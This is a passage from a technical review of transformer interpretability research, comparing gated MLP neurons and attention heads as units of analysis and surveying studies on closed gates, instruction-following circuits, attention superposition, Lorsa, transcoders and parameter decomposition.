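| Gate | Input | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | next word often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises it weakly | "again" is plausible, for example after "once" |
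| positive | positive | about 15%, together with the next row | raises it | none found |
| negative | positive | | lowers it weakly | none found |

In the most common case, the two reading vectors give opposite indications of whether "again" is present, and the neuron lowers "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggested in 2025 that this may stop the model from choosing "again" where a similar adverb fits better. In the second row, both reading vectors indicate that "again" is present. The gate's negative value then reverses the neuron's usual behaviour, so a depletion neuron strengthens the word it reads.

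That second case is the most interpretable, but its activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron reaches 3.48 and −5.12 in other cases. A list of the strongest activations overall would have missed this case, which is a good reason to sort activations by sign.

The expectation from the weights failed because the stream vectors don't point in random directions. If they did, two reading vectors with a cosine of 0.72 would give opposite signs about 25% of the time. For this neuron, they do so for at least 67.7% of tokens, so the stream vectors it reads must be concentrated in the fairly narrow region where the signs differ.

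### Enrichment neurons with closed gates

The reversal seen in the "again" neuron affects many other neurons. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between the cosine similarity of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ and how often a neuron's gate value is positive. Neurons classified as enriching by their weights therefore tend to have negative gate values, at which they weakly remove what they read.

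In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) measured the combined effect in ten gated models with up to 8 billion weights. They call a gate closed if its value is zero or negative, and 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token. They call a neuron strengthening if its reading and writing vectors are aligned at all, a much looser criterion than a cosine of 0.5. In the early-middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons are strengthening.

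On average, a gated MLP layer writes against a direction in its input by 15% to 46% of that direction's size. Strengthening neurons with closed gates account for at least 59% of this effect, although each subtracts only a little of what it reads. The effect varies widely between directions, and the layer amplifies between a fifth and a third of them.

To check the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average opposition fell to 0.02, compared with 0.29 in a copy that received the same training with an unchanged gate. The altered model predicted text somewhat worse, with a loss of 2.89 instead of 2.72. Removing the negative part abruptly, without further training, broke all ten models, so treating Swish as ReLU is a poor approximation for them.

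This complicates the most natural reading of Gerstner and Schütze's results. They suggest that the conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add related facts to the representation of a concept, such as facts about Ireland at the word "Ireland", and that late depletion neurons remove information the model doesn't need for its next prediction. But on average, layers full of enrichment neurons shrink what they read, even though one might expect them to add to it.

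The two findings are still compatible, because Swish never goes below −0.28 but has no upper limit. A neuron could strengthen "Ireland" a great deal on the few tokens that open its gate, and weaken it slightly everywhere else. The appendix of the 2025 paper lists several conditional enrichment neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that activate on single country names, including "Ireland", "Egypt" and "Denmark". These neurons fit that explanation, but Gerstner and Schütze describe most of these extra analyses as quick and dirty.

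A proper test would be to remove the neurons of one class and check whether the model loses the corresponding ability. The May 2025 version of the paper includes plans for such ablations but no results. Dam and Gopalakrishnan altered the gates of all neurons together, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the classes. They also cite a September 2026 follow-up, *Weakening Neurons* by Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues. According to their summary, neurons with opposed reading and writing vectors have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. This is evidence that closed gates matter, but the claim that enrichment neurons supply facts about concepts needs a separate test.

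### Why GPT-2 and OPT look different

In gated models, depletion neurons appear mostly in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues' cosines for GPT-2 instead show them mainly in earlier layers. Voita and colleagues also found neurons in OPT's early layers that suppress the token they detect. Gerstner and Schütze attribute the difference to gating, since GPT-2 and OPT have ungated neurons with a single reading vector. They add that the OPT result comes from activations, so those neurons may not have opposed reading and writing weights.

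Dam and Gopalakrishnan provide a mechanism that makes this explanation more convincing. Suppose a small vector $\delta$ is added to the stream. An ungated neuron's output changes by roughly

$$f'(x \cdot w_{in})\,(\delta \cdot w_{in})\; w_{out}$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. ReLU's slope is never negative. The slope of GELU, GPT-2's function, is negative for inputs below −0.75, but it never falls below −0.13, so its effect there is small. To work strongly against $\delta$, the neuron therefore needs a writing vector that opposes its reading vector. For a gated neuron, leaving aside the change in the gate itself, the output changes by

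$$\text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{gate})\,(\delta \cdot w_{in})\; w_{out}$$

The first factor is now the value of Swish, which is negative whenever the gate is closed. An aligned neuron with a closed gate has the same dampening effect as an opposed neuron without a gate. Early-middle layers can therefore shrink their inputs in both gated and ungated models, even though their cosines have opposite signs. In the ungated models GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, the median cosines in those layers are about −0.10 and −0.36, respectively.

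This doesn't account for everything. OPT-1.3B shows no such shrinking on average, so the token-suppressing neurons that Voita and colleagues found must be doing something more specific. Opposed neurons also hardly made up for the altered Qwen model's lost dampening, although the model's further training was short. GPT-2 and OPT differ from the gated models in age and training data as well as in gating. Still, an analyst should not apply a class from one architecture to the other, because the same cosine can correspond to opposite effects.

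## Heads and neurons compared as units of analysis

Attention heads and neurons both add vectors to the residual stream, so an analyst can ask the same questions about each. For Llama 3.1 8B, the answers are:

| Question | Attention head | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| How many are there? | 1,024 | 458,752 |
| How many independent directions can one write in (its rank)? | Up to 128 | 1 |
| What determines its input? | The QK matrix, through competition between positions | The vector at its own position, measured along two reading directions |
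| Does it move content between positions? | Yes | No |
| What does a weight-based description return? | A table of token pairs, scores for named relations, or pairs of directions | Angles between three vectors, and a list of tokens for each vector |
| What does that description leave out? | Whether the head attends to the tokens in question | How often the gate is open, which can reverse the neuron's effect |
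| How many of the model's 8 billion weights do they hold in total? | About 1.3 billion | About 5.6 billion |

The embedding and unembedding matrices hold most of the remaining weights, so even a perfect account of every head would leave out most of the model. But a method can cover a unit without explaining much about it. The cosine classes cover every neuron, but the label "conditional enrichment" doesn't specify what the neuron enriches, and more than half of OLMo-7B's neurons fall into the catch-all class of orthogonal output. Descriptions of heads, such as "time periods to longer ones", are more specific, but people could see a pattern in only about half of the heads that Elhelo and Geva sampled.

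### What a single writing direction allows

A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the stream, which contributes $a\,w_{out}U$ to the logits. A larger activation scales these scores without reordering them, and a negative one reverses their order. The neuron's own contribution can therefore rank at most two different tokens first: the top token of $w_{out}U$ and the top token of its negative. A ReLU neuron can rank only the former first. A gated neuron can rank either first because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

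A single gated neuron can do only part of what the six-token country head does. Suppose its gate vector detects any of the three countries, its input vector has 1 for France, 0 for Egypt and −1 for Japan, and its writing vector has 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo. At "France" its activation is 0.73, so it promotes "Paris". At "Japan" its activation is −0.73, so it promotes "Tokyo". At "Egypt" it writes nothing. Different weights could make it promote "Cairo", but then it could no longer promote both "Paris" and "Tokyo". Three neurons, one for each country, could promote all three capitals, but only at the position of the country's name, whereas the head can promote the capital at a later position.

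The same reasoning limits a neuron's relation score. On name copying in Pythia 12B, where the name itself has to come first, a neuron could get at most 2 of the 113 names right, or 0.02, while the best head scores 0.65. The limit is looser when the target only has to be in the top ten. For country to capital in GPT-2 xl, a neuron could score 20/43, or 0.47, if ten capitals were at the top of its list and ten others at the bottom. This would pass the 15% threshold of MAPS but is far below the best head's 0.98.

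A second direction makes much more difference than one might expect. Consider a head that gives the right capital a score of 1 and each of the other two −0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row is minus the sum of the other two, so a head of dimension 2 can produce this table and still rank the right capital first for all three countries. It could do the same for 45 countries by spacing the capitals evenly around a circle. The right capital would then score 1 and its nearest neighbours 0.99, so small errors would change the ranking. Two directions are therefore enough for any number of different answers, but more directions make the answers easier to tell apart.

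*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that even a large head writes to only a small part of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, a head writes to 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, or about 3%.

For fixed attention weights, a head's output is linear in its input, so the OV matrix can't write something only when two features are both present. A gated neuron can, because it multiplies two readings of the same vector. For example, it can promote "review" only where the model also predicts a verb. A head can do something similar through its QK matrix, but that matrix combines a reading of the current position with a reading of the position the head might attend to.

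### Neuron classes and head types

Enrichment neurons resemble copying heads, since both write back what they read. Depletion neurons resemble heads that suppress copying. Orthogonal output neurons resemble heads that map one thing to another, such as countries to capitals. The analogy has some mathematical basis, but it is not an established equivalence.

Without its activation function, a neuron is the matrix $T = w_{in}^{\top} w_{out}$, with both vectors written as rows. Applying it twice gives

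$$T^2 = w_{in}^{\top}\,(w_{out} \cdot w_{in})\, w_{out} = (w_{in} \cdot w_{out})\, T$$

The number in brackets is the only eigenvalue of $T$ that can differ from zero. It is positive for enrichment, negative for depletion and zero for a perfectly orthogonal output. The country head also has only zero eigenvalues. The cosine that Gerstner and Schütze compute is therefore a one-dimensional version of Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue test for copying, with the vocabulary left out. The formula also shows that any neuron with a nonzero cosine would meet Feng and Li's scaled idempotence condition perfectly. Only 4% to 8% of heads come close, so the condition is informative for heads but not for neurons.

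The analogy between copying heads and enrichment neurons is imperfect. A copying head usually carries a token to a different position, while an enrichment neuron strengthens information already present at the current position. A head can also have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and so copy some tokens while suppressing others, whereas a neuron has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

Attention weights are always positive, so a head can vary how strongly it writes in response to a given vector but can't reverse the direction. A neuron's output does reverse when its gate is closed, which is why enrichment neurons can weaken what they read.

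The copying test for heads and the cosine used to classify neurons can also disagree about token mappings. Researchers test copying by feeding in a token's embedding and checking whether its unembedding score goes up. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, these two directions for "France" may be nearly unrelated. A neuron that read one and wrote the other would pass the copying test, but the cosine between them would make it an orthogonal output neuron. The opposite can also happen, as with the neuron that counts as enrichment although it turns "Ireland" into "Dublin". A neuron's class is therefore not reliable evidence of its token mapping, and the number of orthogonal output neurons is not a count of relations.

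### One head with three unrelated functions

MAPS found relations from more than one category in 11% to 38% of the heads it classified, depending on the model. Luger and colleagues describe a clearer case in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had studied this early-layer head for its part in tracking the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, it does three things:

- It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, which helps to compute the line's width.
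- It attends from the end of a year to its beginning. The tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It attends between the pieces of a long word, for instance from "ability" to "interpret".

Three functions account for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw. To check that the head treats these cases differently, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it writes most. To each set they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the vectors for the three functions formed separate clusters. This is good evidence but not proof, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. A stronger test would be to build three heads that each do one job and see whether together they reproduce the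 original. Luger and colleagues propose this test but have not run it.

Even the simplest of the three functions had an unexpected limit. The attention patterns and feature attributions both suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They do not explain the cut-off. Since there are only 1,000 endings to try and the head is in an early layer, it would be easy to look for an explanation in a table of QK scores for "1" and each ending.

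Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write its results in different directions that a later layer can distinguish. A neuron can't do this because it writes in only one direction. A gated neuron could add its vector for one feature and subtract it for another, but this would still store two features in one dimension.

The argument holds only if a head's writing directions are reasonably free of other signals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads have 131,072 writing directions in total, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, so some of them must overlap. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether superposition is involved in the line-width head.

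Narrow labels can also hide other functions in less dramatic cases. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a previous-token head that puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and investigates what the rest is for.

### The difficulty of describing a high-rank unit

The extra directions that let a head keep its functions separate also make it harder to describe. A gated neuron has three vectors to interpret. A head in Llama 3.1 8B has up to 128 pairs of directions in its OV matrix and up to 128 more in its QK matrix, with no uniquely correct way to choose either set. Luger and colleagues point out that researchers have little experience interpreting such objects.

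Splitting up a polysemantic head wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. The answer-selection head may well have a single function that needs many directions. Luger and colleagues suspect that some head functions need only two to six directions, a range in which other researchers have had some success, but that other functions may need nearly all of the directions.

Researchers can train a transcoder, a wider substitute for an MLP layer in which few units are active at once. Like a neuron, each unit writes in a single direction, but the units are often easier to interpret than the original neurons. Attention layers have no equally convincing substitute.

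A neuron with one direction can still be complex, because each of its vectors can mix several concepts. The analyst has fewer vectors to describe than for a head, but each may need a longer description.

### Experiments that change both kinds of unit

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a common summary in which heads gather information from across the text and MLP layers process it at each position. This summary doesn't specify how much of a given behaviour depends on heads and how much on MLP layers.

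Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, studied how models follow instructions. They compared a base Llama model with a version of it trained to follow instructions. To represent an instruction, they took the average difference between the trained model's residual stream on prompts with and without it. They then copied one unit's weights from the trained model into the base model and measured how far this moved the stream towards that direction:

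$$\frac{F(\text{base with one unit replaced}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Here $F$ is the similarity between the stream and the instruction's direction. A value of 1 means that one unit's weights account for the whole difference between the models. Copying a unit's weights shows whether it can produce the signal, so they also copied each unit's activation to see where the signal has an effect.

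Sun and colleagues' main example was an instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Removing the early neurons reduced performance more, and restoring them recovered much more. Removing or restoring later neurons also had strong effects, and their writing vectors corresponded more clearly to output tokens. The important heads attended more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons form the control signal, heads read and route it, and late neurons carry it out.

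They also looked for the neurons that feed the important heads. Across six instructions and three models, the overlap between these neurons and those found by copying weights averaged 34–37% over the top 20 heads and reached 54–57% for the best-matching head. The smallest model has more than 200,000 neurons, so two random sets of 2,000 would share only about 1%. The overlap therefore supports the idea that the neurons found by copying weights feed the heads, even if most of the heads' input remains unexplained.

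The comparison favours neurons in some ways. For each head, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, because groups of heads share their keys and values. If training had changed what a head reads from the instruction, the copied weights would not have included that change. They also chose the heads by activations and the early neurons by weights, so the contrast between the two could partly reflect the selection method. Instruction training had changed MLP weights more than attention weights, so copying neurons transferred more of the change. Still, the same broad division appeared for all six instructions, although the particular neurons varied.

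Sun and colleagues tried to locate the important neurons from parts of their weights. Using the two reading vectors recovered most of the effect, while using the writing vector alone did much worse. In these models, training seems to have had more effect on when the neurons respond than on what they write.

The number of units also affects what is practical. On three consumer graphics cards, testing every head individually took 6 minutes for the 3-billion-weight model and 52 minutes for the 13-billion one. Testing every neuron took 25 hours and 20 days respectively. A gradient-based estimate took less than half a minute in each case. In all three models, about two thirds of its top 20 heads matched those found by individual testing. For the top 1,000 neurons, agreement fell from 80% in the smallest model to 49% in the largest, so the estimate was less reliable for neurons in the model where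 testing them individually takes longest.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a different arrangement for questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" In their main model, Gemma 3 12B, the negation reduces some heads' attention to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and promote cities in general. Neurons then promote a particular alternative, such as "Paris". The top 1% of neurons in the later layers (3,533 neurons) account for 39.7% of the estimated positive effect on the alternative. Returning either the selected heads or the selected neurons to their values on the question without "not" changed the model's preference more than returning random ones. But the researchers selected heads by changes in attention and neurons by their effect on the answer, so their method partly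 builds in the difference between the two roles.

### Where a wrong minus sign comes from

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a behaviour in which heads seem to matter much less. Five models with 14 to 72 billion weights calculated determinants and integrals, and sometimes wrote one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct solution. The researchers replayed each solution up to that sign and measured the wrong sign's lead (its logit minus the opposite sign's). They then removed parts of the model at that point.

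In Qwen-2.5-72B, the wrong sign led by an average of 5.19 logits across 147 determinant errors. Removing the strongest of the tested heads reduced the lead by 0.17 and corrected none of the errors. Removing the part of five late MLP layers' output that favoured the written sign reduced the lead by 2.52, so the strongest tested head had less than 7% of the layers' combined effect.

That comparison sets one head against five whole layers, each with thousands of neurons. It doesn't show that a neuron matters more than a head, since Agarwal and colleagues didn't test individual neurons. Comparing one head with one MLP layer is somewhat fairer, although it still favours the MLP:

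| Change in the wrong sign's lead, determinants | Strongest tested head | Strongest tested MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.16 | −0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −1.79 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Phi-4-14B | −0.46, then +0.01 when repeated | −0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | −0.17 | −0.46 |

The evidence against using heads as the unit of analysis is strongest in Llama. In Qwen, removing every head in one important late layer at once also corrected none of the 147 errors. In Mistral and Phi, neither kind of unit had much effect alone, and removing the selected MLP layers together did little on average.

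Agarwal and colleagues tested only 5 to 12 heads in each model, chosen mainly by their direct contribution to the logits, and removed them only at the position where the model writes the sign. This test could easily miss a head that acted earlier in the solution or mainly through later neurons. In Gemma, two late heads made almost no direct contribution on integrals, yet removing one lowered the lead by 0.45 and removing the other raised it by 0.51. Removing the best single MLP layer lowered it by 0.63. Direct contribution can also overstate a head's importance. In Phi, one head had a larger direct contribution than any MLP layer, but removing it had no lasting effect.

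The study supports only the conclusion that late MLP layers write the sign and that no tested head does so alone. It does not explain how the model arrived at the wrong sign, and heads may play a larger part in that.

Studies that rank heads and neurons together disagree about which matter more. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its search chose MLP units almost exclusively, and attributes this to their greater number and stronger combined effect. It counts 24,576 MLP units and 384 heads in GPT-2 medium. That is 1,024 MLP units per layer, the width of the residual stream, so they appear to be coordinates of the MLP output and not neurons as defined here. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), heads made up most of the top-ranked units for the task studied, though the share of neurons grew as the list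 got longer. A head is much larger than a neuron, so short lists favour heads. Neither result establishes which kind of unit matters more in general.

### Explaining heads and neurons through each other

Gemma's late heads show why an analyst may need to look at neurons to understand a head. If a head acts mainly by activating a neuron, the head's direct effect on the vocabulary can be misleading, but the analyst can also use the neuron's reading vector to interpret the head's output.

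Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, did this for GPT-2 Large. They first looked in the last five layers for neurons whose writing vectors closely match one token. For each neuron, they collected the 20 prompts that activated it most and measured

$$h \cdot w_{in}$$

where $h$ is what a head wrote on that prompt. A high value means the head helped to activate the neuron. They counted a head as active if its value was at least two standard deviations above the average, and kept heads that were active on some of the neuron's prompts but not on others. GPT-4 then described what distinguished the two groups.

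One neuron promotes "as". One head activates it in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". Another neuron promotes "number", and different heads activate it for rankings ("number one") and for identification ("mobile number"). A list of the texts that most activate a neuron would mix these uses, but looking at which head activates the neuron separates them.

Such clear cases are not typical. When GPT-4 used its descriptions to predict whether a head would be active on new prompts, the average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Removing heads gave better support for the links. Removing a head lowered the predicted token's probability more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it wasn't, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes tested.

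The method requires real prompts, but it has a counterpart that uses only the weights. Multiplying the embeddings by $W_{OV}\, w_{in}^{\top}$ gives one number per token, which estimates how much the head would excite the neuron if the head attended to that token. This is the token table with a neuron in place of the output vocabulary, and it has the same limitations on the input side.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, use heads to find important neurons. They studied two models that take both images and text on four tasks, including answering questions about pictures and reading text in them. They first found the 25 or 30 heads that each task depended on most, by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They then scored each neuron by how much its contribution to the right answer fell when they replaced the outputs of those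 heads.

Silencing the top 1% of neurons reduced performance by much more when the ranking took the important heads into account:

| Average drop in performance | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked using the important heads | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Neurons ranked using random heads | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Neurons ranked without heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| Random neurons | 1.2% | 2.0% |

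Many of the neurons that matter therefore depend on what particular heads write. The experiment doesn't compare the importance of heads and neurons, because it uses heads only to select neurons. The method also can't find neurons whose output the heads read, such as the early neurons that Sun and colleagues identified. Replacing a head changes nothing in earlier layers, so neurons there get no score.

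*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests whether a neuron acts through a later head. The test activates the neuron and measures the effect on the prediction, then repeats this with the head held at its original value. If the effect shrinks, the neuron was acting through that head. Combining the two approaches could trace a signal from early neurons through a head to late neurons, though each step requires running the model.

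### Which unit to choose

Heads are the natural choice for studying how information moves from one part of a text to another. A neuron can respond to information that has reached its position, but studying the neuron doesn't show how the information got there. Heads are also better candidates when looking for a mapping with many possible outputs, such as names to themselves or countries to capitals, because a single neuron can't produce the whole mapping. There are also so few heads that searching their weights takes little compute. If a head has a high relation score, the next step is to check its attention on real prompts.

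Neurons are useful for studying when a model promotes or suppresses a particular word or concept. A neuron's weights determine both when it activates and what it writes, and its effect is comparatively easy to name because it writes in a single direction. The activation condition needs more careful interpretation because the gate can reverse the neuron's effect. Based on evidence from Sun and colleagues, neurons also seem to be the better starting point for locating what instruction training changed, although this is one study of models trained for one purpose.

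Studying only heads or only neurons risks mistaking part of the mechanism behind a complete behaviour, such as answering a factual question, for the whole. A head may retrieve a fact that a neuron then turns into an answer, or a neuron may prepare the signal that determines what the head retrieves. An analyst can start with the heads, because there are few enough to test one by one, and then use the connections between reading and writing vectors to narrow down which neurons to examine.

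## Computations spread across several heads

Relation scores, salient mappings and singular directions all describe one head at a time. They can therefore miss a function, such as mapping countries to capitals, if it is split across several heads and no single head shows it.

### Two heads that are each wrong

Suppose two variants of the country head, A and B, always attend to the same country with full weight. They write the following amounts towards Paris, Cairo and Tokyo, in that order:

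| Token read | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1, 2, −2 | 1, −2, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Egypt | −2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, −2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Japan | 2, −2, 1 | −2, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |

Suppose head A, on its own, maps France to Cairo, Egypt to Tokyo and Japan to Paris, and head B also ranks a wrong capital first for every country. Together they rank the right capital first every time because their errors cancel. A country-to-capital score that counts only the top-ranked token would be zero for both heads. Removing either head would make the model's answers wrong, but it would not show what that head contributes.

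An analyst could find this function by adding the two tables. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has only 496 pairs of heads, so the analyst could try them all. But real heads attend to different positions with different weights, and these vary from text to text, so there is no single correct way to add their tables.

The usual argument for expecting a function to be split between heads is attention superposition, the idea that a layer carries out more functions than it has heads by spreading each over several heads. There is little reason to split a function between two heads that do nothing else. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the term only for cases where functions outnumber heads, since heads can also share a function when there are enough heads for every function. For example, GPT-2 small's three name movers all copy names, and this is clear from examining each head alone.

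An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that attention superposition can arise in a toy model, where two heads learned to represent five attention functions the researchers had defined. It tended to appear only when the OV side of the model was sparse. The LessWrong discussion of *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* includes an objection to this kind of reasoning. If a model uses an algorithm the researcher hasn't understood, its heads will look like a jumble of the functions the researcher expected, even without superposition. The objection is at least as serious for real language models, because nobody knows in advance what their functions are.

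In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some functions were spread over several heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear from a few heads together. Heads A and B would qualify. The heads that Claude Haiku 3.5 uses to decide where to break a line do not qualify, because each makes sense alone, even though together they implement something complex. Luger and colleagues would also be interested in a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

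This standard is demanding, but it is the right one for deciding whether studying single heads misleads an analyst. The main relevant studies of trained models were already public by then and are worth checking against this standard.

### Replacing an attention layer with simpler units

Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the combined output of all heads in an attention layer, at a single position, from a few learned features. Because this output is a sum over heads and the positions they attend to, an analyst can calculate how much each head and position contributes to a feature's activation.

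He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that several heads often contribute to one such feature, and they take this as evidence of attention superposition. This evidence is weak, because three name movers that all copy "Mary" would also contribute to one feature.

*Progress on Attention*, a 2025 progress report from Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes two practical drawbacks of these autoencoders. Heads' contributions to a feature change with the prompt, so the feature has no fixed set of heads. The features also don't help explain why the heads attend where they do.

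Jermyn and colleagues prefer multi-token transcoders. These take the residual stream before a layer, at every position, along with the attention weights of that layer's heads. For each feature $m$ they learn a reading direction, a writing direction $d_m$ and one number $\ell_h^m$ for each head $h$, which sets how much the feature relies on that head's attention. If $g_j^m$ is the feature's activation at position $j$, its activation at the later position $i$ is

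$$b_i^m = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \ell_h^m\, a_{ij}^h \Big)\, g_j^m$$

and it writes $b_i^m d_m$ there. Summing over features gives an estimate of what the attention layer writes. (A variant estimates the residual stream after the whole layer, MLP included.)

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to whatever is surprising, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s, or the place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before, which is possible because the numbers $\ell_h^m$ can be negative. A single head can't do this, since its attention weights are all positive. These features would therefore be good candidates for functions that exist only across heads, but Jermyn and colleagues don't know what the features do.

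To test for superposition, they also trained transcoders in which each feature had to use a single head. These usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Some of that gap could come from heads that duplicate one another, because a function that three heads each carry out in full would need three single-head features instead of one. The single-head features also attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated, which is harder to explain by duplication. One would expect this result if each head's attention pattern mixed several functions and a combination of heads cancelled the unwanted parts.

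They also found signs of functions that span layers. An autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. But they picked the two layers with the clearest induction heads, and the later layer can still read much of what the earlier one read. The reduction could therefore reflect the same information appearing in both layers' value vectors.

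Jermyn and colleagues call their overall evidence of attention superposition "significant", but describe the single-head comparison as only a moderate update. They ask readers to treat the report like remarks at a lab meeting. Jermyn and Luger also worked on the more cautious 2026 paper. The report and the paper are compatible, because an average over many features can be evidence that superposition is common without identifying a specific behaviour to check.

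He and colleagues replace the attention weights as well. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, receives the same input as an attention layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Each of its units is a small attention head with one reading direction $w_v$ and one writing direction $w_o$. At position $i$ the unit computes

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(x_j \cdot w_v)$$

and writes $z_i w_o$, where $A$ is the unit's own attention pattern. Only the units with the largest $z_i$ write anything. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units stand in for the 12 heads of each layer, with 64 active at a time, and the replacement has eight times as many weights as the original layer.

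One unit in layer 5 performs induction only for the word "you", for instance after a repeated "thank" or "with". Heads 5.0 and 5.7 of the original model contribute almost equally to it. The two heads clearly share a function, but both are induction heads, so the function could be found by studying either one alone. He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. They don't identify a unit whose function can't be seen in the individual heads, so Lorsa doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard either.

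A computation can still be spread across several units when the units are smaller than attention heads. When Llama 3.1 8B completes "36+62=", three Lorsa units retrieve the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so an analyst would need to look at all three units to identify the number.

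Lorsa units are about as interpretable as autoencoder features, according to an automated test of how well descriptions predict activity. Lorsa units scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. However, most of the units never became active, and early attempts failed to find pairs that work together as previous-token and induction heads do.

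### One writing direction per unit

Autoencoder features, multi-token transcoder features and Lorsa units each write in a single direction. This makes their output as easy to describe as a neuron's, and it can separate the functions of a polysemantic head. Luger and colleagues object that using single-direction units also splits up functions that need many directions. The original six-token country head would become three units, one for each capital. Copying and succession would split into far more units, none of which would represent the general rule.

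He and colleagues' own examples fit this objection. Their list of Lorsa units in Pythia-160M has separate entries for induction on "ve", last names, abbreviations and Italian text, and three units with the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses". Some of these units may be real specialisations, but others may be fragments of one copying operation that the design could not represent any other way.

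Regrouping the pieces partly solves this problem. Jermyn and colleagues found that many induction features rely on nearly the same combination of heads, so an analyst could treat a cluster of these features as one function with many writing directions. Cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, although the researchers had expected only small clusters for simple associations between tokens and large ones for copying. The features of a two-layer autoencoder gave the same result. There therefore seems to be no natural number of directions per function, and any fixed number, including one, will probably be wrong for many functions.

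None of these methods reduces the reading side, the choice of where to attend, to something equally simple. Lorsa's accuracy fell when He and colleagues shrank the query and key matrices, so they kept the matrices at full size and shared each set among 64 units in Pythia-160M, or 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. A group of units with shared queries and keys is almost an ordinary head, except that only some of its writing directions are active at a time. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one query direction and one key direction, but couldn't match the originals with a reasonable number of active pairs.

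### Splitting the weights themselves

The company Goodfire's *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, dated April 2026, takes apart the weights of the original model instead of training a substitute for its layers. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c r_c^{\top} u_c + \Delta$$

Each part reads along $r_c$ and writes along $u_c$, as in singular value decomposition. But there can be more parts than the matrix has dimensions, their directions need not be at right angles, and training selects them by their effect on the model's predictions.

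A second network estimates how necessary each part is at each position, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the part by a number between $g$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A part with $g = 1$ is therefore unchanged, while a part with $g = 0$ may be scaled down by any amount, even to zero. Training uses both random multipliers and adversarial ones, which an optimiser selects from the permitted range to disrupt the output as much as possible. Further penalties keep the number of necessary parts low.

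The adversarial test detects parts that seem unnecessary only because their effects cancel. Suppose one part raises the score for "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary parts together would miss them. An adversary would remove only one, which would change the answer. The test also discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because leaving the unused copies on would make the output too large.

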